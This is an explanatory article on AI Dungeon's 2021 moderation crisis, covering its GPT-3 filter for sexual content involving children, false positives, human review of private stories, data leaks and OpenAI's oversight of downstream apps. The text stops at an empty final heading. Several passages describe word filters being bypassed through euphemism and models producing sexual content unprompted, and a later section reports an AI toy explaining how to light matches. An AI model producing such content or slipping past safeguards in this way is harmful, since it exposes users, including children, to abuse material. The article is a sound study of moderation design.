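# Nick Walton's AI Dungeon as an early case of generative AI misuse

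## What was AI Dungeon, and what happened in 2021?

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it receives) writes the story together with the player. Nick Walton made the first version in 2019, while he was a computer science student at Brigham Young University in Utah, and later founded a startup, Latitude, to run it. From 2020 the game depended on GPT-3, a model from the AI company OpenAI. In April 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Latitude switched on a filter to stop the game from producing sexual stories involving children. The filter was software that blocked or flagged text judged to break this rule, and Latitude told players that its staff would read flagged stories. Many players protested, including people who did not object to the rule itself.

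### How a turn works

A story opens with a few sentences of setting. In an example reprinted in 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, an essay on the game's history, the player is a wizard named Ragnar who has reached a ruin in search of a magical book. The model continues the story, and Ragnar learns that fire has destroyed the book. The player then types an action in ordinary English, such as "search for another book". The game rewrites the action as a sentence in the second person, adds it to the story and sends the text to the model. The model returns a likely continuation, in which the wizard goes back the next day and finds a smaller, older-looking volume, and the player takes another turn. Players can edit or delete a passage they dislike, or ask for another. They can also type narration directly, so a finished story mixes human and machine sentences.

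Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that the model predicts the next word from the words before it. By training on 40 gigabytes of text, it also learns roughly which events tend to follow others, for example that a character who gets stabbed might die.

In its early years, AI Dungeon worked almost entirely with text. It sent words to a model and got words back, whereas a conventional game stores its rooms, objects and characters and consults that store at every step. Latitude later enlarged the passage sent to the model each turn to the last eight exchanges, and let players pin facts that the game would send every time, but these additions were also just text. A character's age, for instance, existed in the program only as words in the story, if the story mentioned it at all.

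AI Dungeon had no list of permitted commands. Older text adventures recognised a fixed set of commands and printed passages written in advance, but Walton promised in his launch post for AI Dungeon (2019) that "Any thing you can express in language can be your action". He had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts to change its style or behaviour) on interactive stories from the website ChooseYourStory. This tilted the prose towards adventure fiction, but the model kept what it had already absorbed from millions of web pages, and players soon found that they could interview Mahatma Gandhi. The model had also absorbed sexual writing from those pages. A studio can keep sex out of an ordinary game by not writing any, but Latitude would have had to find a way to remove it.

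### From a hackathon to GPT-3

Walton had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers. He liked that a player can attempt anything and that a human referee, the dungeon master, decides what happens. At a hackathon (a short programming event) in March 2019, he tried to use a small version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, as the referee. The results were barely coherent, and players could only pick from a menu of actions the model generated. A couple of thousand people tried it after he put it online that spring.

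In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2, which was more than ten times as large as the first version it had released. OpenAI had held the full model back for months, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce abusive or fake posts. Walton added it to his game, replaced the menu with a free text box and launched the result on 5 December. A hundred thousand people played in the first week. Each new session transferred about five gigabytes of model data, which cost Walton's university laboratory $50,000 in three days. He took the game down, and fans arranged for players to share the file among themselves. Walton then founded Latitude with his brother Alan to build a commercial version. By February 2020 the game had more than a million players.

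Later figures are harder to interpret. In August 2020, Publishers Weekly (2020) reported Walton's count of more than a million monthly active users and 18.5 million adventures. The following spring, OpenAI's website reported more than 20,000 players a day. Even if a different 20,000 people had played every day, the monthly total would have been only 600,000, so either the audience had shrunk or one of the counts was inaccurate.

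AI Dungeon began using GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Tom Simonite's WIRED article *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) dates the change to July, while 50 Years of Text Games dates it to June. Subscribers paid $10 a month for the strongest version, called Dragon. In its announcement, Latitude called the technology "a paradigm shift for games and entertainment in general", and OpenAI used AI Dungeon in its own marketing. Players immediately noticed the improvement in quality. One veteran player told WIRED that the model had also become more inventive with sexual themes.

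The change also gave OpenAI some control over the game. Anyone could download and run GPT-2, but OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model, so Latitude now paid to send in text and receive a continuation. This made OpenAI the upstream provider, the company that supplies the model, and AI Dungeon a downstream application, a product that another company builds on that model. The text that players typed now passed through OpenAI's systems, including unpublished stories they had not shared with other players.

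### What Latitude knew before 2021

Problems with sexual content began within days of the December 2019 launch. Some players sought it out and were delighted that the model wrote it fluently. Others complained that the model brought up sex unprompted, for example when a character mounted a dragon to travel. Walton wrote on the game's Reddit forum that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", and that the company was working on filtering technology. WIRED also reported a more serious complaint from the game's early months. Players had noticed that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and they posted warnings online.

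Latitude responded with an optional "safe mode", which removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Because the filter checked vocabulary rather than subject matter, it could miss content that avoided those words. Some players found that the erotic writing improved with safe mode on, because the model used analogy and euphemism instead. Latitude also tried automatic word replacement in 2020 but dropped it. By early 2021 safe mode was on by default, but a Utah Business reporter who switched it off for a first game, playing a princess trying to rescue her kingdom, saw the story turn graphic very quickly.

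Walton spoke to the same reporter in February 2021, two months before the crisis. "It's not something we expected," he said of the pornography. He said the developer of a traditional game starts with nothing and has to program every possibility, while with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to work out how to add constraints, which he called a challenging problem. Six months earlier, he had made the commercial case for the game to Publishers Weekly by saying that writing every possibility by hand costs too much. He valued the freedom, and said Latitude was less interested in restricting content than in giving users "the ability to avoid types of content they don't want".

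This was an accurate account of the technology, but as a policy it mainly helped players whose stories took an unwelcome turn, as in the dragon ride. It did much less about players who deliberately asked for prohibited material, because they had no wish to avoid it. Latitude banned people who had used the game to generate sexual content featuring children, but only after its staff learned of it, and Walton told Utah Business that the company had no intention of policing players' stories. He also said that it was still looking for ways to constrain the model and did not yet have the answers.

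### April to August 2021

The crisis itself took little more than a week to develop.

- On 19 April a security researcher told Latitude about a flaw, found the day before, that allowed an outsider to download unpublished stories in bulk.
- On 26 April Latitude turned on the new filter without telling anyone. Players started to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in some of their sexual stories, and began to guess at the reason.
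- On 27 April Latitude explained itself in a blog post. It had "zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors", as Screen Rant (2021) quoted the post, but remained committed to "freedom of thought and expression" and would go on supporting sexual content between consenting adults. The post added that Latitude reviewed what the filter flagged.
- On 28 April the researcher published the flaw, which Latitude had by then fixed, in *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021).

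Utah Business dates the filter to 26 April, a day earlier than the researcher does. Latitude's post of Tuesday 27 April, quoted by ActuIA, begins with "Yesterday", which supports the earlier date.

Players objected to false positives (permitted text that the filter wrongly flagged) and to human review of flagged stories. They were also angry that they had learned of the change from an error message. VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes Latitude as admitting, "We did not communicate this test to the Community in advance." Players criticized the rule itself less. Those who spoke to VICE accepted that Latitude had to moderate content. One player quoted by Utah Business thought almost everyone could accept a ban on underage material, but feared that the list of forbidden subjects would grow.

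The damage was considerable for a company of about 20 people. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks. Players announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Volunteer moderators of an unofficial Discord server largely shut it down so they could sleep. Within a few days, more than 6,000 people joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a rival that did not yet have even an early test version. In February, Walton had talked about freedom as one of the game's powers. He now told VICE that every technology company faced a "tension between user freedom and community safety."

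WIRED's report in May made OpenAI's role more widely known. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the magazine. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want." Then, on 27 May, Latitude learned that someone had posted around 100 fragments of players' stories on the message board 4chan. The source was a contractor who had been labelling text for OpenAI.

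The dispute eased in August. Mid-month, Latitude announced a new filtering approach, agreed with OpenAI, that was meant to produce fewer wrong flags; Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes the announcement. Latitude also ended human review that month. It took nearly six months to describe the April security flaw to its players, according to Gizmodo Australia (2021).

### Who raised the problem?

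Roughly a year earlier, players had complained publicly about sexual scenes involving children. Published accounts differ on which of the two companies then raised the matter with the other.

WIRED and Latitude give different accounts of which company acted first. WIRED reported that a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to generate sexual stories involving children, and that OpenAI asked Latitude to take immediate action. In *OpenAI and Filters*, an AI Dungeon help page from about 2023, Latitude says it became aware "in early 2021" that players were publishing such stories and started the conversation with OpenAI itself. Latitude says OpenAI then changed its content policy and gave it very little time to comply.

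Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, supports the first version. In *Moral hazard*, an essay that appeared in DT Next, he writes that in the spring of 2021 he "discovered a crisis" at a prominent customer with a text-based role-playing game, almost certainly AI Dungeon. GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* reports that he gave much the same account in a later interview. His account is weaker support than it seems, because WIRED also got the story of the discovery from OpenAI. Utah Business also reports that OpenAI raised its concerns first, but it takes Altman's statement from WIRED and may well have taken the sequence from there too.

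Better evidence comes from Latitude, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* explains that the contractor behind the May leak had been labelling text to help OpenAI identify sexual content involving children. The text included AI Dungeon stories that OpenAI had passed on without Latitude's knowledge. So OpenAI was running its own search by late May at the latest, though it is less clear when that search began.

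Both accounts could be largely true. Latitude's is about published stories early in the year and WIRED's is about what players were typing in April, so Latitude could have raised the first problem with OpenAI some weeks before OpenAI's monitoring found the second. WIRED's account of what prompted the April filter looks stronger. It was published within weeks of the events, Latitude's spokesperson responded to the magazine at the time without disputing that OpenAI had issued a warning, and according to even the later help page, OpenAI set the deadline. The only source for the claim that Latitude went to OpenAI first is Latitude itself, writing about two years later in an apology that also stresses how much was outside its control. A dated message between the two companies would settle who raised the issue first, but none of these accounts quotes one.

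## Could private stories be checked accurately, and without people reading them?

In April 2021, Latitude banned sexual content involving children but still allowed sex between adults. To enforce this rule, a filter had to detect child characters, detect sexual scenes, and determine whether a child was part of the sexual scene. The mistakes players reported suggest it could not reliably do any of these.

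### Why matching words fails on fiction

Players told WIRED that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. Another player, Kagamirin02, told VICE that in a nonsexual story about a mother, the filter stopped the model from mentioning her children at all, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. The same player posted a screenshot of a flag that appeared right after a swear word in a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle. Walton told VICE that these flags were errors, and that Latitude was working on the filter and on a way for players to report false positives.

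Latitude described the software only in general terms, later calling it "a simple filter solution". Techdirt calls it a blocklist (a list of forbidden words or phrases), and the errors fit that description. The game had used such lists before. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (Hua and Raley, 2023) examines the published code of an early version and describes a profanity filter that replaced any of 114 words with asterisks. The paper calls the list arbitrary, noting that it omits "goddamned".

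Profanity is fairly easy to filter because swear words can be recognized without context. The 2021 rule was about what happens to whom in a story, which a list of words can't determine. A novel about a marriage might have children at breakfast in one chapter and sex between their parents in another. A filter that checks whether the whole story mentions both children and sex would flag it. A filter that checks one sentence at a time would not, but it would also ignore what the story had already established about its characters.

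The filter also let through passages it should have caught, and VICE reported that some players had posted screenshots of them. Making the filter more lenient, so that it stopped flagging harmless passages about laptops and mothers, would have let more of these through.

Latitude could have made stories easier to check by banning all sexual content, since software can detect sexual language more easily than it can work out a character's age. But the company had promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, which many players wanted.

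### Who wrote the offending text?

Even a correct flag did not show that the player had done anything wrong. Utah Business reported that most of the game's explicit text came from the model, which turned a player's prompt into a detailed scene. Sometimes, as with the dragon ride, the player had not asked for explicit text. Once such a passage was in the story, the game sent it back to the model on the next turn, so the model was likely to write more like it unless the player deleted the passage.

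Part of the cause was the training data. Latitude says on AI Dungeon's help page about the crisis that players found unsafe material in the stories it had used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then discovered that the base model (the general model before fine-tuning) also contained unsafe data. OpenAI controlled the base model, so the game kept producing prohibited text, and Latitude banned some players "for content they didn't write". The first version of the filter also banned people automatically. Latitude says that some of these bans were errors but does not say how many.

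Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023) write in *The Ethics of AI in Games* that a clear chain of responsibility is often lost between the original data, the models and the systems that use another company's AI. A single passage in AI Dungeon could be shaped by the author of a training story, OpenAI, Latitude and the player, but only the player risked a ban.

Latitude could probably have checked stories more accurately with the records it had. The security researcher who copied stories in April 2021 separated the players' inputs from the model's text, so the game evidently stored which was which. If Latitude had based its bans only on what players typed, it would have spared people when the model introduced prohibited content they hadn't asked for. Some cases would still have been unclear, because a short input can be an innocent action or a deliberate attempt to steer the model toward such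 content, and often the only way to tell is to read the story around it.

### How many flags would be wrong?

Permitted stories probably far outnumbered prohibited ones. If so, most of a filter's flags could be wrong even if it judged most stories correctly. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* reports that players created about 343,000 stories in four days of April 2021. The example below uses that number, but its other numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that 1 story in 1,000 breaks the rule, and that the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

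| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 309 | 34 | 343 |
| Permitted | 3,427 | 339,230 | 342,657 |
| Total | 3,736 | 339,264 | 343,000 |

Only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Checking every flag would mean reading about 930 stories a day. At five minutes a story, that would take almost ten of the company's 20 people a full working day.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 1 story in 100 broke the rule, nearly half of the flags would be right, but there would be about 1,600 flagged stories to read each day. If instead the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of permitted stories, nearly half of the flags would also be right, and there would be about 160 to read each day, which a small team might manage.

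A filter may wrongly flag more than the 1% of permitted stories assumed in the example. The stories in the researcher's sample had about 21 player inputs each. If a filter checks every input separately and its errors fall at random, it must be wrong about no more than roughly one permitted input in 2,000 to keep wrongly flagged stories to 1%.

The arithmetic may also explain why people described the same filter so differently. Screen Rant found that the safeguards mostly seemed to work and that wrong flags seemed to be the exception, while players filled the game's Reddit forum with examples of wrong flags. Both could be right, because the filter in the example leaves 99% of permitted stories alone and still produces more than 3,000 wrong flags in four days.

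Other services have had similar trouble since. Researchers at the University of Chicago studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious content well, but fiction writers complained that the tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. Identical requests could also get different results. People who post about moderation are more likely to have had a problem with it, so the posts cannot show how often filters fail.

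### What did human review involve?

Latitude said it reviewed flagged stories to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. VICE reported that the company later explained the procedure on Discord. A reviewer would stop reading if the flag looked mistaken, but if it looked correct, the reviewer "may look at the user's other stories for signs" of prohibited use, so a single flag could expose everything a player had written in the game.

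Walton defended the practice to VICE, saying that people looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service. In those cases, he said, a Latitude developer checked that the automated system was accurate and that any prohibited content was removed. But checking a filter's accuracy requires reading stories that turn out to be innocent, and with a filter like the one in the example, most of the stories reviewed would be innocent. Walton may have meant only that the filter rarely flagged anything, but he gave no count.

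Many players objected to any reading of stories they had not shared. Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told WIRED that the community felt "betrayed". Mimi and other players accepted that Latitude could police publicly visible content. One man told VICE that he used the game to explore fantasies his wife did not share. He thought it was bad enough that a broken algorithm could expose one of his stories, and called reading further "frankly an outrage".

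The hardest case involved a player called CabbieCat, who had used the game to deal with having been sexually abused as a child. CabbieCat called the game "an excellent therapeutic tool" because players could pause or edit a scene at will. Such a story may contain the very subject the filter was meant to detect, and learning that a stranger had read it could badly hurt its author. CabbieCat compared the new policy to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along" and did not believe that Latitude had made the change to protect victims.

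There was still a reasonable case for some review. Latitude's automatic bans had already punished innocent people, and a human reader could quickly catch errors such as mistaking a laptop for a child. Some stories might also require more than blocking a reply. After the contractor's leak in May 2021, Latitude learned that one player may have typed real names and places into the game. If a story described the abuse of a real child, someone might need to alert the authorities, which a filter that only blocks text would not do.

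These arguments support checking a flag before punishing anyone, and perhaps acting on signs of danger to a real person. They do little to justify searching a player's other stories because one invented scene broke a rule. Latitude ended human review in August 2021. The company later wrote that OpenAI had required the practice, and that Latitude agreed with players who called it an invasion of privacy.

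### What did the leaked stories contain?

The best evidence of how private these stories were came from the security researcher, AetherDevSecOps. The flaw exposed stories from as far back as December 2019. The researcher had reported it once before and Latitude had fixed it, but it came back, so this time the researcher published an account to put pressure on the company. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* says that, to the company's knowledge, nobody else used the flaw to access data.

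AetherDevSecOps collected the 343,000 stories, then removed multiplayer games, copied stories, opening scenarios, everything the model had written, and all but the first five stories from each player. The researcher searched the remaining 188,000 stories, which contained 3.9 million player inputs, for two sets of words. Words that people use only in a sexual context appeared in 31.4% of the stories. When the researcher added words that can be innocent but are often adult, the share rose to 46.3%.

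The analysis counted stories in which a player had typed at least one word from the lists, so a long adventure with a single ambiguous word counted towards the 46.3%. It did not measure how much of the text was sexual, and so does not support VICE's opening statement that roughly half of the game's content was porn. It also did not measure how many stories involved children, so it cannot show how common the prohibited material was. The researcher called both percentages lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. That is fair for stories containing adult words, but any word search will also count some stories that are not sexual. Latitude declined to give WIRED its own figures.

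The analysis made human review look more intrusive. AetherDevSecOps compared the stories to an adult website's data, which a thief could use for blackmail, and argued that players would now have to watch what they typed. The researcher had also copied hundreds of thousands of private stories, and reported deleting them after computing the statistics.

### How does the Walls Approach work?

Latitude first made the filter's mistakes less disruptive. Under the arrangement it announced in August 2021, an input that triggered OpenAI's filter no longer stopped the game. Latitude's own models responded instead, though more slowly, so a player whose story had been wrongly flagged could keep playing.

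In 2022 Latitude published the Walls Approach, a policy of limiting what the model may write in unpublished play without penalising the player. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* describes the system, which handles a turn roughly as follows:

1. The player types an action, and the game sends the relevant parts of the story to the model.
2. The model writes several possible replies.
3. A filter checks the replies for content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children.
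4. The game shows the player a reply that passes.
5. If none passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened and suggesting ways to continue.

Latitude says that reaching step 5 has no consequences for the player and that people never review these cases. Its rule is worded more narrowly than in April 2021, when it covered any sexual or suggestive content involving minors. A survivor's story can describe abuse without promoting or glorifying it, but the filter still has to distinguish that story from one that does.

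Having the model write several replies reduces the number of interruptions. If it writes three, and each independently has a 20% chance of failing the check, all three fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). This is optimistic, because the same model writes all three replies to the same story. If the story is about a mother at home with her children, every reply may mention the children. Suppose instead that replies fail 80% of the time in one fifth of turns and 5% of the time in the rest. The average is still 20%, but all three fail in about 10% of turns.

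The extra replies also give prohibited text more chances to pass the filter, a drawback Latitude does not discuss. If the model writes three prohibited replies and the filter misses 10% of such text, the chance that at least one passes is 27%, again assuming independence, compared with 10% for a single reply. A system that shows any reply that passes therefore needs a stricter filter than one that makes a single attempt.

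### How private are the stories now?

Latitude encrypts stories, scrambling them so that nobody can read them without a key. A language model cannot continue scrambled text, so the game has to decrypt the relevant parts of a story before sending them to the model. It also decrypts a story to show it to the player. Encryption would protect players if someone stole a copy of the database, but it would do less against a fault like the one in 2021, when the game's own servers gave stories to someone who should not have had them.

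Other companies may handle the readable text too. For its optional safety settings, Latitude sends the model's replies to an outside firm, Hive, which scores them. Latitude says in *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* (current in 2026) that Hive deletes the text immediately and that nobody there looks at it. Players have to trust both companies on this. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) suggests that developers run a model on their own machines, with safeguards suited to the game, because providers' filters interrupt fantasy stories. This would also send less of a player's text to other companies.

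Latitude's staff still read some unpublished text if the player shares it. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, another 2026 page, answers "No", except when players give permission during a support request or submit feedback that includes their current prompt. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* adds a third exception. It acknowledges that the filter is "not always 100% accurate", and a player who thinks it has made a mistake can press a button to continue, which sends the story anonymously for review. Latitude does not say whether a person reviews it. Even without the account name, a story may not be anonymous if the player has typed real names into it.

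Latitude checks published material more closely than private stories. An AI system rates each AI Dungeon scenario before publication, and a creator who disagrees with the rating can request a human review. Latitude also separates published from private content on Voyage, its newer role-playing platform. According to its *Voyage Community Guidelines*, moderators do not review private and unlisted worlds, where only the Walls Approach applies.

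This privacy removes most of Latitude's ability to identify people who keep trying to produce prohibited material. Even if the filter blocks a thousand attempts by one player, Latitude's policy is not to suspend or ban players for anything they do in private play. Its staff also would not normally find out if one of those stories was about a real child.

Latitude could count how often each account triggers the filter, without anyone reading a story, and act only on very high counts. That would probably catch some persistent abusers. But the filter wrongly flags some players more often than others. Someone who mostly writes about family life could repeatedly trigger a poor filter for the same innocent reason, and that player would look like an abuser from the count alone.

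## Who should police an app built on another company's model?

Both Latitude and OpenAI could watch for persistent abuse. From the summer of 2020, every turn that used GPT-3 passed through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could decide which requests to answer.

### How could OpenAI control the game?

OpenAI had several ways to control its GPT-3 customers. It could refuse access to applicants, and it said it would vet them carefully. It wrote the content policy that customers had to follow, and it could require them to run text through its filters. It could also monitor their requests and cut off access for those who broke the rules.

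Cutting off AI Dungeon's developer would have taken the GPT-3 version of the game away from every player, including those who had never written anything prohibited. But OpenAI did sometimes cut customers off. In 2021 it learned that the game designer Jason Rohrer was letting people build their own chatbots on GPT-3, and that one man had built a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. NDTV reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the project or shut it down, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused to add the tool, and OpenAI ended his access.

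OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but WIRED reported that it had exempted Latitude. Meanwhile, OpenAI was promoting AI Dungeon as an example of what its technology could do. According to Latitude's launch announcement, the two companies had also spent several weeks testing the Dragon model together and fine-tuning it on data from the game.

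A likely reason for the exemption is that the standard filters would have ruined the game. Latitude later complained that these filters blocked fantasy violence as well as sex. OpenAI could still have asked for a narrower filter before giving Latitude access. The problem was already public, because players had been posting warnings about children in sexual scenes since the game's early months.

### What did OpenAI demand in 2021?

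Information about OpenAI's demands comes mainly from Latitude, which published its account about two years later, after changing suppliers. According to AI Dungeon's help page, OpenAI was then Latitude's only supplier of language models. OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit depictions of the sexual exploitation of children, a decision Latitude says it agreed with. OpenAI then gave Latitude a choice between building its own filters "in a very short time frame" and adopting OpenAI's stricter ones. Latitude built its own, and blames the deadline for the rushed result. It says the risk of a shutdown "was real" and that OpenAI required human review of players' stories. On another help page, Latitude adds that OpenAI's team had to approve all of Latitude's communications.

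OpenAI said much less in public. It told WIRED that it discovered the problem in April. If so, Latitude had less than four weeks before it switched on its filter on April 26, which is consistent with Latitude's account of a short deadline.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether Latitude could choose its own filter. By 7 May, an OpenAI spokesperson was saying that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. Latitude may have had a choice at first and lost it when its own filter went wrong.

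The claim about human review is also difficult to check. Latitude did not mention an order from OpenAI among the reasons it gave players in April 2021. If OpenAI was approving Latitude's communications, Latitude may not have felt free to say that OpenAI required the reviews. Even so, its 2021 statements can't confirm what it wrote later.

Latitude had warning well before OpenAI set its deadline. Walton had been talking about filtering technology since December 2019, and the company had already banned players for sexual content featuring children. It had 16 months to develop a filter for at least that material. But OpenAI had let Latitude operate without its standard filters for about nine months, then wanted a solution within weeks.

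### How did players' stories reach 4chan?

Latitude traced the excerpts posted in May 2021 to a company called Taskup, which it had never hired, and asked OpenAI about it. According to AI Dungeon's page on the incident, OpenAI replied that it had been sending text to a data-labelling vendor that used Taskup, and that a single Taskup contractor was responsible for the leak.

One way to improve a filter is to have people label passages that contain prohibited content, then use the labelled examples to train software to recognise it. The workers therefore had to read text that might contain such content, including the AI Dungeon stories that OpenAI had passed on without telling Latitude.

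An unpublished story could pass from Latitude to OpenAI, then to OpenAI's vendor, and then to Taskup, where a worker with no connection to the game would read it. Latitude could tell players what its own staff would do with their stories, but it could not vouch for companies it did not know about. The contractor claimed to have information that could identify one player, but never published it.

Players heard about the leak late, for two reasons. Latitude's lawyers advised it to say nothing publicly until it had reported the leak to all the authorities required by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Latitude now says it didn't need to wait. The announcement also needed approval from OpenAI, whose vendor had exposed the players' stories, and OpenAI took longer to give it than Latitude would have liked.

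Latitude's own security flaw in April had exposed far more text, so keeping all the work inside Latitude would not have made the stories safe. But OpenAI's search for prohibited content created a second way for them to leak. OpenAI told Latitude it had stopped sending samples to the vendor. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by removing names from the samples or asking Latitude which stories it could use.

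### What changed in August 2021?

In August the two companies agreed to apply different rules within the same game. OpenAI's model answered input that passed OpenAI's filter, and Latitude's own models answered the rest. In an announcement quoted by Techdirt, Latitude told players they could now play "without broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies".

Each company could now decide what its own models would write. OpenAI could keep its model from writing adult scenes while Latitude continued to allow them. Both companies still prohibited sexual content involving children.

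Latitude's models replied more slowly, and their writing was probably worse, since Latitude was paying OpenAI for a stronger model than it could build itself. Players whose harmless input triggered the filter by mistake got these replies too. OpenAI's filter still had to check the input first, so the change did little for privacy.

### Where did Latitude and its players go?

Latitude was already looking for another supplier and approached AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that had just launched a language model called Jurassic-1. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) gives two reasons for the switch. The first was OpenAI's restrictions on violence, which AI21, advertising its own service, said made quests and sword fights impossible. This is an exaggeration, at least for the period before April 2021, while OpenAI still exempted the game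 from its filters.

The second reason was cost. Latitude began with AI21's largest model, which had 178 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and then moved to one with 17 billion. AI21 says tests showed the game did not need the larger model, and that the smaller one was cheaper and faster. The savings let Latitude experiment with generating several replies and choosing the best one. The Walls Approach also generates several replies, so a cheaper model made that kind of moderation more affordable.

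Latitude did not leave OpenAI completely. AI Dungeon's *About our Premium AI Models*, a later help page, lists ChatGPT as an option alongside models from other companies. By then, Latitude used the name Dragon, which once referred to a version of GPT-3, for a 17-billion-parameter model from AI21. With several suppliers, Latitude could lose one without closing the game.

Many players had looked for alternatives much sooner. Utah Business reported that NovelAI planned to use GPT-Neo, an open model that anyone could download and run without OpenAI's oversight. NovelAI later adopted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, and fine-tuned it on novels and short stories. It offered encryption for stories and let people import their old adventures. CoreWeave, the cloud company that hosted the service, reported 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers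 after about three months. EleutherAI had no way to monitor those users or shut down NovelAI's copy of the model.

### What did OpenAI say it had learned?

In March 2022 OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a review of its first two years of selling access to its models. The post does not name AI Dungeon, but several of its admissions fit the case, and one of its eight authors, Steven Adler, had led product safety during the crisis.

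OpenAI wrote that it had taken longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it "did not have clear policies on the subject". This fits Latitude's statement that OpenAI changed its content policy during the crisis. OpenAI also said it had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and so had removed toxic training data less aggressively than it might have. That makes Latitude's claim that the base model contained unsafe material more plausible.

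OpenAI had also prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. Its rules and monitoring focused on dangers its researchers had predicted, such as political disinformation and malware. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited how much text the model could produce at once because it was worried about long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations.

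By the time of the post, OpenAI had built software to detect several kinds of prohibited text, including erotic content. It said it still wanted safety requirements that were easy to explain to developers and not too burdensome for them. Such requirements could have helped Latitude in 2020, when it was still deciding how to run the game on GPT-3.

### How does OpenAI police apps now?

OpenAI now states its rules on this much more explicitly. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* lists "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" among the prohibited uses. *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers they are responsible for making sure their users obey the law, and advises them to plan for misuse as early as possible.

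Developers can use OpenAI's free moderation software or build their own filter. This resembles the choice that Latitude describes from 2021, but a developer can now make it before releasing a product. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends that apps require users to log in, and that they send a "safety identifier" with each request. It works as follows:

1. The app converts a player's username or email address into a code that does not reveal it.
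2. The app attaches the same code to every request from that player.
3. If OpenAI detects a violation, it can tell the app which code was involved.
4. The app looks up the account and decides what to do.

OpenAI says these identifiers reduce the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt access for everyone else. If they had been in use in 2021, OpenAI could have pointed Latitude to particular accounts. But OpenAI recommends the identifiers and does not require them. A player could also still be blamed for the model's text, because a request contains the recent story, including passages the model wrote. And adding an identifier doesn't remove real names that a player has typed into the story.

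OpenAI is harsher on its own users than Latitude is on its players. OpenAI says it bans accounts that try to make its models write fictional stories about the sexual abuse of minors, whereas Latitude's Walls Approach blocks such text without penalising the player. An app that promises its players no penalties may therefore struggle to keep that promise if its model provider asks it to act against an account.

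Apps still depend on a provider's willingness to keep serving them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor, an AI coding tool. It said it could not trust the new owner to follow its terms, and proposed a shutoff date 76 days away, the longest notice its contract allowed. SpaceX also owns a competing AI developer, xAI, so outsiders can't easily tell how much commercial rivalry influenced the decision. Latitude had much less time than Cursor, although a provider has good reason to act faster against sexual content involving children.

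### What happened when OpenAI suspended a toy maker?

In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported on Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear discussed sexual topics in depth when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it explained how to light matches in other tests with a model from Mistral. OpenAI suspended FoloToy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Veltman that the company's rules on protecting minors applied to every developer and that it monitored compliance (*Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, 2025).

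Even so, the problem came to light only through outside testers. Part of the difficulty is that a conversation OpenAI would permit with an adult may be unacceptable in a toy. OpenAI may not know from the text whether the user is a child, but FoloToy knows that it sells to children. This is a good reason to make the app's developer responsible for fitting the model to its users, and for the provider to ask what the product is before supplying the model.

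PIRG's RJ Cross welcomed the suspension but called it "far from a systemic fix", as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys, spent a week on a safety review and then resumed sales. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. But Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that two of OpenAI's newest models were among the options on FoloToy's customer portal. This suggests the suspension lasted about two weeks at most, though neither company confirmed that it had ended.

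### Does provider control only move misuse elsewhere?

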